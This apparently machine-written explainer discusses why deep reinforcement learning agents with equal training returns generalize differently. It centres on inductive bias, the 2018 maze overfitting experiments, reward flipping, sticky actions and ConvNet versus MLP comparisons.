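# Inductive bias as an explanation for why deep reinforcement learning agents generalize differently across environments with similar training returns

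## What needs explaining: equal training scores, unequal test scores

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network and its training algorithm form an agent, which acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, collects rewards, and changes its network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. These agents often do very well in the situations they trained in and much worse in new ones of the same type. The size of this drop varies a lot between environments, even when the training scores are the same. One explanation is inductive bias, meaning that a network has tendencies built in before it sees any data, and these suit some environments better than others.

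In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to pick up diamonds and avoid bombs in small mazes, with a best possible score of 2.1. Agents trained on 10 mazes scored 2.1 on those mazes but −0.1 on new ones, while agents trained on 10,000 mazes scored 2.1 on both. The number of training mazes explains that difference, but scores on new mazes also fell when the researchers kept that number fixed and changed the kind of maze, even though training scores still reached the maximum.

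The problem persists in 2026. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that trained for 30 million steps on one configuration of a task and performed stably on it, but scored consistently low on unseen configurations. Agents built on large language models show a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training in one environment usually improved performance in others, but by less than in the training environment, and the size of the improvement depended heavily on the new environment.

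### Returns, levels and the gap

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the maze, and takes an action. The environment then provides a reward and the next observation. The agent's policy, written π(a|o), gives the probability of each action a for each observation o. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities. An episode ends when the agent finishes the task or runs out of time. The return is the total reward over the episode.

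Training changes the network's weights θ. A basic rule, which Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give as background to more refined ones, is

$$\Delta\theta_t = G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where G_t is the reward collected from step t onwards. In words: make each action more probable, in the situation where the agent took it, in proportion to the reward that followed. Nothing in the rule refers to situations the agent has never met. What the policy does there is a side effect of the way a weight change made for one observation alters the output for others, and that depends on how the network is wired.

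A level is one generated instance of an environment, such as one maze layout, determined by a random seed. Researchers can test an agent on levels it didn't see in training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers customarily trained and tested on the same environments. They built a game, CoinRun, with separate sets of levels for training and testing. The common protocol for Procgen, a later suite of 16 generated games, is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range.

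*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalization gap as a difference of two averages. If R(π, L) is the mean return of policy π over a set of levels L, then

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, L_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, L_{\text{held-out}}).$$

For the agents trained on 10 mazes the gap is 2.1 − (−0.1) = 2.2, and for those trained on 10,000 it is zero. An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. The survey points out that a policy acting at random probably has a gap of about zero too, since it does equally badly everywhere. Interpreting the gap therefore also requires the held-out return and the random floor, which is the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. Raw returns can mislead without a reference point of this kind. In Procgen's game Maze, at the easy setting, the usual scale counts a return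 of 5 out of 10 as zero skill.

### Two networks on a small grid

For example, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid might receive 50 input numbers, in two layers of 25. Layer A has a 1 in the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere, and layer B marks bombs the same way.

In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. A unit in the first layer therefore has 50 weights, one for each cell of each input layer. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. If the only bomb in every training level is in the middle of the grid, the input for a bomb in the corner is always zero. Each weight's update is multiplied by its input, so the weight for a bomb in the corner never changes. What the MLP learns about a bomb in the middle therefore doesn't carry over to a bomb in the corner.

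A convolutional network (ConvNet) applies one small filter at every position. Here is a 3 × 3 filter that detects an agent with a bomb directly to its right:

$$y(i,j) = \max\bigl(0,\; A(i,j) + B(i,j+1) - 1\bigr).$$

All the filter's other weights are zero, and its output is 1 only where both conditions hold. The filter fits in nine positions on the grid, so its output, the feature map, is a 3 × 3 grid. In the two levels below, `a` is the agent and `b` is the bomb, with the feature map underneath.

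```
. . . . .        . . . . .
. . . . .        . a b . .
. . a b .        . . . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

  0 0 0            1 0 0
  0 1 0            0 0 0
  0 0 0            0 0 0
```

An agent that learned this filter from the level on the left can use it on the level on the right without further training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a ConvNet as an MLP with some parameters removed and the rest shared. In the grid, nine fully connected units need 9 × 50 = 450 weights. If each unit keeps only the weights for its own 3 × 3 window, 9 × 18 = 162 remain. Sharing one set of weights across all nine units reduces the total to 18.

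Moving the agent and bomb moved the 1 in the feature map by the same amount. This property, where the output shifts with the input, is called translation equivariance. Translation invariance means that the output does not change when the input shifts. If T is a shift, equivariance is f(Tx) = T f(x) and invariance is f(Tx) = f(x). *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that summing an equivariant feature map over all positions gives an invariant output. For example, both feature maps above sum to 1.

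Most ConvNets in use are not fully translation-invariant, partly because they end in dense layers, the fully connected kind found in an MLP. Before the first dense layer, the network flattens the feature map into a list, and every position in the list gets its own weight. In the example, one weight applies to the centre of the feature map and another to the top left corner. If the network trains only on the level on the left, the corner's weight keeps its initial value. The network can then detect the bomb in its new place without having learned what to do there.

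In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found that the Impala-CNN, a ConvNet that many game-playing agents use, has about 84% of its 626,256 weights in the dense layer after the flattening step. When they shifted the objects in the game Bigfish by a few pixels, the agent's action probabilities changed substantially. The probabilities changed less in a version of the network that averaged each feature map to one number before the dense layer.

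In a cleaner check from image recognition, Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven ConvNets on images at the left edge of a canvas, then tested them on the same images elsewhere on the canvas. All seven reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained position. Without earlier training on other images, only DenseNet-121 stayed consistently accurate at the new positions on most of the image sets, and two networks performed at chance there. A ResNet-50 also failed even though it has a layer that averages over positions, possibly because its filters skip some positions. Earlier training on a large photo collection improved every network. So ConvNets can learn translation invariance from data, but they seldom get it from their architecture alone.

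Full invariance is not always useful for an agent in a maze. The filter above already relates the bomb to the agent, so summing over positions loses little. But if a filter detects only bombs, summing its output shows only that there is a bomb somewhere.

### Inductive bias and where it sits

Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without preferences cannot generalize. Suppose a bomb may be worth +1 or −1 in each of the grid's 25 cells, and the agent has tried 10 of them. Of the 2²⁵ possible assignments of values, 2¹⁵ agree with what it has seen. For any untried cell, exactly half of these assignments put +1 there and half put −1, so the data give no reason to predict either value, and more data about other cells will not help. A learner that favours "the same value everywhere" can predict the value of all 15 untried cells, but it will be badly wrong if bombs do not in fact have one value.

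Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. For neural networks, this means the learner's preferences, fixed before it sees data, among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

People disagree about whether such a bias has to rule anything out. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, treat it as the choice of which functions the network can represent, and call that restriction necessary for practical learning. Wilson thinks restriction is unnecessary and usually undesirable. His running example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of each term:

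$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

A flexible model can fit a straight line to points that lie on one, even though it could also fit a much more complicated curve, and still fit a curve when the data call for it. Wilson calls this preference a soft bias. It matters for agents because a large ConvNet with dense layers can fit arbitrary, position-dependent rewards if trained to. The network's bias affects which solution it reaches first, and how much data it needs to get there, more than which solutions it can represent.

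Architecture is the obvious source of inductive bias, and the bias depends on the details of a network as well as on whether it is a ConvNet or an MLP. Cohen and Shashua proved, for a simplified type of ConvNet, that the shape of its pooling regions determines which parts of an image it can relate efficiently. Ordinary square regions favour relations between nearby pixels, which suits photographs, but other kinds of data may need other shapes.

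The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, is another source of inductive bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small MLP on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. From identical starting weights, the Shampoo optimizer, which accounts for how weights interact, produced more compact internal representations than two standard optimizers did, and the network forgot less of the earlier versions. The task was image classification, not reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that optimizers carry biases but not how much those biases matter for agents.

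Hessel and colleagues studied two sources of inductive bias that are peculiar to agents, the objective and the interface to the environment. Many agents do not maximize the return on which researchers judge them, because their designers clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 or discount later rewards. If all the rewards in a game exceed 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often and ignores their size. The interface determines what the agent observes and how it acts. Agents for Atari games typically see shrunken grey images and repeat each chosen action for several frames. Hessel and colleagues replaced these hand-picked settings with ones that adapt during training. The adaptive agent stayed competitive on Atari and, without retuning, did much better on 28 control tasks than the agent with the Atari settings. This is a clear case of built-in choices that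 help in one family of environments and hurt in another, although the experiment measured learning on each task and not transfer to held-out levels.

The interface can also supply an inductive bias that would otherwise come from the architecture. In an agent-centred view, which moves with the agent, a bomb directly to the agent's right always appears in the same cell, so an MLP needs only one set of weights for it. A comparison of architectures has to use the same view for all of them, or it can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the view.

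### From bias to match

An agent with a given network, optimizer, objective and interface has the same bias in every environment, so its bias alone cannot explain why it generalizes in one and memorizes in another. The explanation must include something that differs between the environments. The candidate is the match, meaning how closely the agent's bias agrees with an environment's task regularities, the rules that hold in all of its levels. For example, a ConvNet's shared filters favour the rule that a bomb takes away a point wherever it lies.

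Researchers generally agree that performance depends on how well a model's inductive bias matches its task. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says that the advantage of one architecture over another depends heavily on the data and the task, and *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that the relation between a model's bias and the structure of the world determines performance. But whenever an agent generalizes, one can say afterwards that its bias must have matched. To explain anything, an account based on inductive bias has to name the regularity beforehand and predict which network will benefit.

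The sharpest test is to train each of two architectures in both of two environments that differ in a single regularity. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. In environment 1, a bomb subtracts a point in every cell. In environment 2, it subtracts a point in some cells and adds one in others, according to a map that stays the same in all levels.

| Invented returns: training / held-out | Environment 1: same value in every cell | Environment 2: value depends on the cell |
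|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 2.1 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| MLP | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| ConvNet's lead on held-out levels | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the ConvNet's leads in the two environments, 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7. If the ConvNet had led by 0.7 in both, that would suggest it is the better network for these mazes generally, perhaps because it is easier to train. If both networks had dropped by the same amount in environment 2, that environment would just be harder. Only a lead that appears with the regularity and disappears without it is evidence that the match between network and regularity matters.

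Training returns must be equal, because otherwise a low held-out return may mean only that the agent never learned the task. The number of training levels must also be equal, since a difference there could also explain a low held-out return. Environment 2 must remain learnable too. If bomb values were redrawn for every new level and could not be inferred from the picture, no agent could do well on held-out levels, and the ConvNet would lose its lead whatever its bias.

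## The 2018 maze experiments: training reward does not predict test reward

Zhang and colleagues built their own mazes because a commercial video game would not have given them enough control. In a maze, they could change the walls, the number of training levels or the reward rule while keeping everything else the same. They found that agents with similar training rewards could earn different test rewards, and inductive bias is meant to explain this difference.

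### The mazes and the agent

The mazes come in three kinds. BASIC is an empty room of 9 × 9 cells. BLOCKS is a 13 × 13 room with eight randomly placed single-cell obstacles. TUNNEL is also 13 × 13, but long walls divide it into corridors, which makes it the hardest to navigate.

Every maze contains five objects. A red diamond and a blue diamond are worth +1 each, and a bomb and a thunder symbol are worth −1 each. A key is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. If the agent has not taken the key after 200 steps, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Bumping into a wall gives a reward of −0.01, and ordinary moves give 0. The best possible return is therefore 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1 in every level. An agent that moves at random usually runs out of time, so its expected return is negative.

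The agent sees the whole maze from above as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for each object and one for its own position. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Each level's seed sets the initial positions of the walls, objects and agent, and training and testing use separate pools of seeds.

They trained the agents with A3C, an algorithm in which several workers play separate copies of the game at once and send weight changes to one shared network. Four workers trained the network, while a fifth, the test worker, repeatedly copied the latest weights and played held-out levels without sending changes back. Each run thus produced one reward curve for the training levels and another for the held-out levels.

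Deep reinforcement learning runs sometimes fail because of unlucky starting weights. To filter out these failures, Zhang and colleagues launched 20 runs for each setting, with randomly drawn network designs and learning rates, and reported the few with the highest training returns. The reported agents have equal training returns partly because this selection removed runs that never learned the training levels. The ranking did not use held-out returns, so it did not favour agents that happened to generalize well or badly.

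### Equal training returns, unequal held-out returns

The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels of each kind of maze, for up to about a billion steps. Training returns reached the optimum in every case. Returns on held-out levels rose with the number of training levels and fell as the mazes got harder. Agents trained on only 10 levels did badly on new levels of all three kinds.

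In BASIC, held-out returns rose from −0.1 with 10 training levels to 2.1 with 10,000. The best ConvNet agents averaged 1.2 with 100 levels and 2.0 with 1,000. For the harder mazes, the paper plots curves without giving the numbers. According to its appendix, 100 training levels were enough in BASIC for returns on training and held-out levels to be similar, while TUNNEL took more than 1,000. That description of BASIC is generous, since 1.2 is well below 2.1, but the curves clearly show the contrast between the two mazes.

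Training for too long explains little of this. A few agents with small training sets got worse on held-out levels as training went on, but many agents' held-out performance stayed flat, especially with larger training sets.

Memorization cannot explain the successes either. Even if walls take up the outer ring of cells in BASIC, there are about 10 billion ways to place five objects and an agent in the remaining cells. Ten thousand training levels cover at most one in a million of these. An agent that earns 2.1 on new levels must have learned something that carries over to layouts it did not see in training.

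The difference between maze types is harder to interpret. TUNNEL and BASIC agents had the same number of training levels and the same training returns but generalized differently. However, TUNNEL is bigger than BASIC, its walls vary from level to level, and its routes are longer. A thousand levels cover less of that variety, and a single wrong turn in a corridor can waste the episode. Either problem could lower held-out returns whatever the network's inductive bias.

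Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their platform game CoinRun with RandomMazes, a game with mazes 3 to 25 cells wide. With 8,000 training levels, agents scored about 98 out of 100 on the training levels of both games. On held-out levels they scored 97 in CoinRun and 83 in RandomMazes. The gap in RandomMazes closed only at around 128,000 training levels. The two games again differ in more than one way. The agent in RandomMazes saw only the cells around it and needed a memory module to find its way, and the researchers suspected that this module generalized poorly.

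### Reward flipping: how much the agents could memorize

An agent that generalizes well might simply be unable to memorize its training levels. To test this, Zhang and colleagues adapted an experiment from image recognition. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) had shown that standard networks easily learn training images whose labels have been replaced with random ones. Those networks did no better than chance on new images, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over.

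The version for mazes is called reward flipping, and it works on each training level as follows:

1. Reverse the sign of each object's reward with probability p, independently of the other objects.
2. Draw these reversals from the level's own seed, so that they are the same whenever the agent returns to that level.
3. If every object now has a negative reward, draw again.
4. Multiply all the rewards by whatever number brings the best possible return back to 2.1.

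Suppose only the red diamond flips, from +1 to −1. The agent can now earn at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, by taking the blue diamond and then the key. Multiplying every reward by 2.1/1.1, or about 1.91, makes the blue diamond worth 1.91 and the key 0.19, which add up to 2.1 again. The red diamond, the bomb and the thunder symbol now each give a reward of −1.91. If the bomb alone flips instead, the best total is 3.1 and the multiplier is about 0.68.

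The image is the same whether a red diamond gives a positive or negative reward, so the agent can determine the diamond's value only by recognizing the level from its layout. Held-out levels keep the original rewards.

The table gives the average returns of the best three ConvNet agents in BASIC, first on training levels and then on held-out levels.

| Training levels | No flipping | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
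|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

At p = 0.5, the sign of each object's reward is random. The agents still earned almost the maximum on 1,000 levels, which required memorizing about 4,000 random signs for the diamonds, bombs and thunder symbols alone. With 10,000 levels the training return dropped to 1.2, which still took a lot of memorization. An agent that could navigate but knew none of the signs would earn close to zero, because any object would be as likely to lose it points as to gain them. In TUNNEL the agents ran short of capacity sooner, but they still earned well above the random floor on 10,000 randomized levels.

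The row for 1,000 levels is the clearest example. The room, the type of network and the number of levels are the same across the row, and training returns stay between 2.0 and 2.1. Held-out returns fall from 2.0 to −0.1, a difference that could not be predicted from the training returns alone.

At the bottom right of the table, however, the experiment's design guarantees failure on held-out levels at p = 0.5. In training, a diamond is as likely to lose the agent a point as to earn one, so the agent has no reason to prefer diamonds to bombs, yet the held-out levels reward that preference. The low score therefore does not measure how well the agent generalizes, though the training returns in the p = 0.5 column do measure its capacity.

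Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a fair test of generalization should have a single policy that is optimal in all the training and test tasks. A benchmark violates this condition if, for example, gravity varies between a simulated robot's tasks but the robot's observations don't show it. A policy that sees only the current observation then can't be optimal under both low and high gravity, because the best action differs. They argue that such a benchmark becomes more like a test of memorization.

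Flipped mazes fail in a slightly different way. The layout identifies the level, so a single optimal policy exists. It looks up the signs for every training layout and prefers diamonds everywhere else. But at p = 0.5, nothing in training gives the agent a reason to prefer diamonds in new layouts, so the test is unfair even though an optimal policy exists.

Irpan and Song also note that even when this condition holds and one policy is optimal everywhere, other policies can do equally well in training and worse elsewhere. In the ordinary mazes, for example, an agent can earn 2.1 on ten training levels by following the rule "take diamonds, avoid bombs, finish with the key" or by memorizing a route through each level. Both policies earn the same return, so which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias.

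The column for p = 0.2 is more informative than the one for p = 0.5 because the original rule still holds for four objects in five at p = 0.2. When the number of training levels increased from 1,000 to 10,000, the training return fell from 2.0 to 1.6 while the held-out return rose from 1.1 to 1.5. A plausible explanation is that the agents could memorize the exceptions in 1,000 levels but relied on the rule when 10,000 levels contained too many to memorize. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

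### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers in 2018 knew that testing an agent on the games it had trained on could overstate its ability, and they usually added randomness to address this. Most Atari games are deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and a program can exploit this without learning to play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses one such program, the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of button presses and replays it without looking at the screen. The Brute had outscored the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

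The same paper introduced sticky actions as a countermeasure. If the agent chooses action a_t at step t, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\zeta,\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \zeta, \end{cases}$$

where ζ is the stickiness, usually 0.25. Every so often, in other words, the game repeats the agent's last choice and ignores the new one. This wrecked the Brute, whose score in the game Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. DQN, a deep learning agent that does look at the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

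Zhang and colleagues showed that DQN's result does not rule out memorization. They tested sticky actions and random starts. Random starts put the agent in a random cell of a level without moving the walls or objects. They used each method during training to see whether it prevented overfitting, and after training, on the same levels, to see whether it exposed agents that had already overfitted.

The methods helped a little to prevent overfitting. In BASIC, random starts raised held-out returns somewhat, and sticky actions gave similar results, alone or combined with random starts. But agents could still fit even randomized training levels almost perfectly. In BLOCKS, combining the two methods made it harder for agents to memorize large numbers of randomized levels. In TUNNEL, the combination did not significantly change training returns. Held-out returns improved, but agents still overfit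 seriously.

Sticky actions and random starts mostly failed to detect overfitting. Agents trained on few levels, or with randomized rewards, did badly on held-out levels but kept high returns on their training levels when the researchers added either method or both. Even at a stickiness of 0.99, where the game nearly always executes the agent's previous choice, returns dropped only slightly. A stricter version, which repeats the last action the game executed, ruined agents' returns whether or not they generalized well. In both versions, the curves for agents with 10 training levels looked almost the same as those for agents with 10,000.

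Individual episodes suggest why. One agent trained on 10 TUNNEL levels collected both diamonds efficiently on one of those levels. When sticky actions were turned on, they pushed it off its route several times, but each time it stepped back and carried on, losing only a few hundredths of a point. Because the agent chooses its actions with some randomness, it had probably visited the neighbouring cells during training and learned what to do there. Zhang and colleagues describe such an agent as having a "soft" lookup table, one that tolerates small disturbances.

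The same agent failed under a larger disturbance. When the researchers started it in a different corner of the same level, it stayed trapped there for all 200 steps, collected nothing, and lost 1.34 points from wall bumps alone. On a held-out level, it collected one nearby diamond and then never got out of its starting corner.

Random starts exposed overfitting in this agent but not in another, which had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards. That agent had seen enough mazes to learn to navigate, so from an unfamiliar starting cell it still went straight to the objects that gave positive reward in that level, which happened to be the two that normally subtract a point. Because the rewards were random, it had learned nothing about which objects would give positive reward in a new maze. The researchers picked these episodes by hand as illustrations and based their conclusions on the averages.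 They preferred random starts to sticky actions for their own mazes, but preferred held-out levels to both.

Later work found randomness more useful for preventing overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun and replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones. This improved scores on held-out levels more than any of the standard image-recognition remedies they tried, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. They expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments.

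Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain how varied starting points can help with levels the agent has never seen. Their example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. In each of four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. An agent that always walks straight to the goal sees each colour with only one correct move, so it can learn to choose its move by colour. It then fails when the background is white. If it also trains from the other arms in each level, it sees every colour with every move, so colour is no longer a useful cue.

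Weltevrede and colleagues turned this into a training method. An exploring policy first moves the agent around for a random number of steps, and the agent learns only from what happens after that. In Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent must pass through narrow doorways to find a goal, training this way on 200 levels raised returns on 200 held-out levels. Exploring more throughout training helped less, probably because the agent's estimates of future reward were less accurate in the extra places it visited.

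This fits the small gains from random starts in the 2018 mazes. Varied starts can break an accidental link between scenery and action, so that the agent does better by following the real rule. When rewards are fully randomized, there is no rule to learn.

Researchers can also look for memorization inside the network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured the mutual information between an agent's internal representation and the training level it is in. This quantity is zero when the representation gives no clue to the level and grows as the level becomes easier to identify. Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward, and the two often share most of one network. When the researchers gave each its own network in Procgen, the actor's representation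 carried 20% less information about the level and the critic's carried 35% more. Knowing the level apparently helps predict reward, so sharing a network may push the actor towards recognizing levels too. The measure detects the kind of recognition that reward flipping forces on an agent, without changing any rewards.

### Separate levels become standard

Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test levels even for games that already contain randomness. In the same month, April 2018, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) argued for the same separation in *Gotta Learn Fast*. They complained that reinforcement learning research tended to "train on the test set", and released a benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, with 11 reserved for testing. Agents could practise for a million steps on each test level, so the benchmark measured how fast an agent adapts more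 than how well it plays a level it has not seen before. Even so, after about 50 million steps of joint training, further gains on the training levels no longer improved results on the test levels.

The few dozen hand-made Sonic levels turned out to be too few. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, reports that agents struggled to generalize from them and that progress was hard to measure. CoinRun removed this limit by generating as many levels as researchers wanted, and Procgen did the same for a range of games.

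In 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* listed 55 environments suitable for testing generalization, 21 of which generate levels from a seed. It argued that all reinforcement learning research, not only work on generalization, should test on held-out seeds by default. It also pointed out that choosing a seed does not let researchers control what varies between levels. They cannot, for example, test whether an agent copes with new wall patterns but not with new object positions. The 2018 mazes allowed more control, since the researchers could change the reward rule and keep the layouts.

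The train/test split is now routine. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) calls Procgen's version of it the standard protocol, and *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) tests its grid-world agents on 1,000 unseen levels. Sticky actions are also still used for their original purpose. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the current documentation for the Atari games, lists them as on by default with a probability of 0.25, the highest value at which human players noticed no delay.

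The 2018 result still appears under the newer protocol. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), agents trained for 25 million steps on the Procgen game Heist averaged 6.94 on their training levels, about twice the random floor of 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, slightly below the random floor of 3.15.

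## Swapping the network in the same mazes

Zhang and colleagues found that their agents could memorize thousands of random rewards, yet often generalized to new levels in ordinary mazes. In the last part of their paper, they proposed inductive bias as the reason and tested the idea by replacing the ConvNet with an MLP and training again in the same mazes.

In an ordinary maze, an object is worth the same wherever it lies. Reward flipping removes this regularity by making an object's value depend on the level. A ConvNet's shared filters suit ordinary mazes, while an MLP has to learn about each cell separately. If generalization depends on how well the network matches the environment, the ConvNet should beat the MLP on held-out levels of ordinary mazes, and its advantage should disappear when the rewards are random.

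### Returns of the three kinds of network

The researchers ran the comparison only in BASIC, the empty 9 × 9 room. They trained MLPs, the ConvNets from their earlier experiments, and a set of larger ConvNets with more layers and more filters. Without flipping, all three kinds reached the maximum of 2.1 on their training levels, whatever the number of levels. Their returns on held-out levels were:

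| Training levels (no flipping) | MLP | ConvNet | Larger ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Both kinds of ConvNet beat the MLP in every row. Even the MLPs trained on 10,000 levels did slightly worse than the ConvNets trained on 1,000.

The next table shows the returns with 10,000 levels as the flipping probability p increased. Each cell gives the training return, then the held-out return.

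| p (10,000 levels) | MLP | ConvNet | Larger ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.6 / 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 / −0.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 |

At p = 0.5 the MLP and the ordinary ConvNet do equally badly on held-out levels, as the explanation predicts. The comparison is cleaner with 1,000 levels, because every training return is 2.0 or 2.1. In that setting, the ConvNet's lead on held-out levels is 0.4 without flipping and shrinks to 0.1 at p = 0.5, where it scores −0.1 and the MLP scores −0.2.

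Zhang and colleagues included larger ConvNets to rule out the simpler explanation that ConvNets generalize because they are too small to memorize. Based on the layer sizes they list, and excluding output layers, the ordinary ConvNets had about 1,800 to 88,000 weights, while the MLPs had about 356,000 to 2.7 million. The MLPs also fitted the random levels slightly better than the ordinary ConvNets (1.3 against 1.2).

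As a group, the larger ConvNets, which had up to about 7.6 million weights, memorized random levels better than the MLPs (1.6 against 1.3) and still generalized better in ordinary mazes. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain the ConvNets' advantage.

This control has a small flaw. For each cell, the researchers ran 20 training jobs and picked each job's design at random from a list. The list for the larger ConvNets has eight designs, but two of them are small ones from the ordinary list. The agents that scored 2.0 in ordinary mazes may therefore have had different designs from those that scored 1.6 on random levels. This probably matters little, since about 15 of every 20 jobs would have used a large design, but results for one fixed design in both settings would have ruled out this difference.

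Later work also suggests that bigger ConvNets don't always generalize worse. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a ConvNet with 823,000 parameters memorized less than a similar one with 622,000. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024), Jesson and Jiang reduced the average gap to the best possible score from 0.58 to 0.36, partly by adding filters to each layer. They also changed how the network handles successive frames, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

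### Weight sharing is only one of the differences

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ConvNets' lead to the reuse of filters across positions. But ConvNets also have locality, meaning that each unit, unlike those in an MLP, takes input from only a small neighbourhood. Locality alone could help in a maze, since what matters for the next move is often right beside the agent.

A locally connected network has the same small windows as a ConvNet, but each position has its own weights, which separates the effect of locality from that of shared filters. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) compares the three types of network on three image-recognition datasets. The gap between locally connected and fully connected networks was much larger than the gap between ConvNets and locally connected ones. If mazes are like photographs in this respect, most of the ConvNets' lead in the 2018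 experiment came from locality, not from shared filters.

Weight sharing does help in other settings. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares a ConvNet with a locally connected network, which lacks weight sharing, on artificial languages with several layers of hidden structure. The locally connected network learned the shallowest layer about as quickly as the ConvNet but needed noticeably more training than the ConvNet for each deeper layer.

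Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, worked out the benefit of sharing filters exactly for a simplified case. They trained both kinds of network to imitate a ConvNet, so the task suited shared filters perfectly. When the inputs at different positions were uncorrelated, the two networks followed the same learning curve, but the locally connected one took P times as many steps, where P is the number of positions. This is because each example corrects a shared filter once per position but an unshared filter only once.

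A much smaller change to the network than the one in the mazes can also affect how agents generalize. When Trumpp and colleagues compared the Impala-CNN with their averaging version of it in the easy setting of Procgen, the two networks had similar training scores, but the averaging network did better on held-out levels. Both networks share their filters, so the difference must come from how they process the filters' output. Zhang and colleagues list the convolutional layers of their agents but do not specify how the last feature map connects to the output, so it is hard to know how position-independent those agents were. Even a ConvNet without dense layers can detect absolute positions from the edges of the image, according to *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), and every position in a 9 × 9 room is close to an edge.

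The held-out return also combines two skills: knowing which objects are worth taking and reaching them before time runs out. The published averages don't show which skill the MLPs lacked. The MLP trained on 10 levels averaged −0.6, which could mean that it took bombs or that it got stuck and received the −1 penalty for running out of time. Shared filters could help with either skill, because "move right if a diamond is to the right" and "diamonds are good" both apply across the whole room, and flipping leaves the movement rule intact.

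*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows that a plain comparison of two networks can mislead. In a small grid world where agents saw only part of the map, a network with memory beat an MLP by 25 percentage points. The lead held up across 30 pairs of runs, and memory seemed the obvious reason for it.

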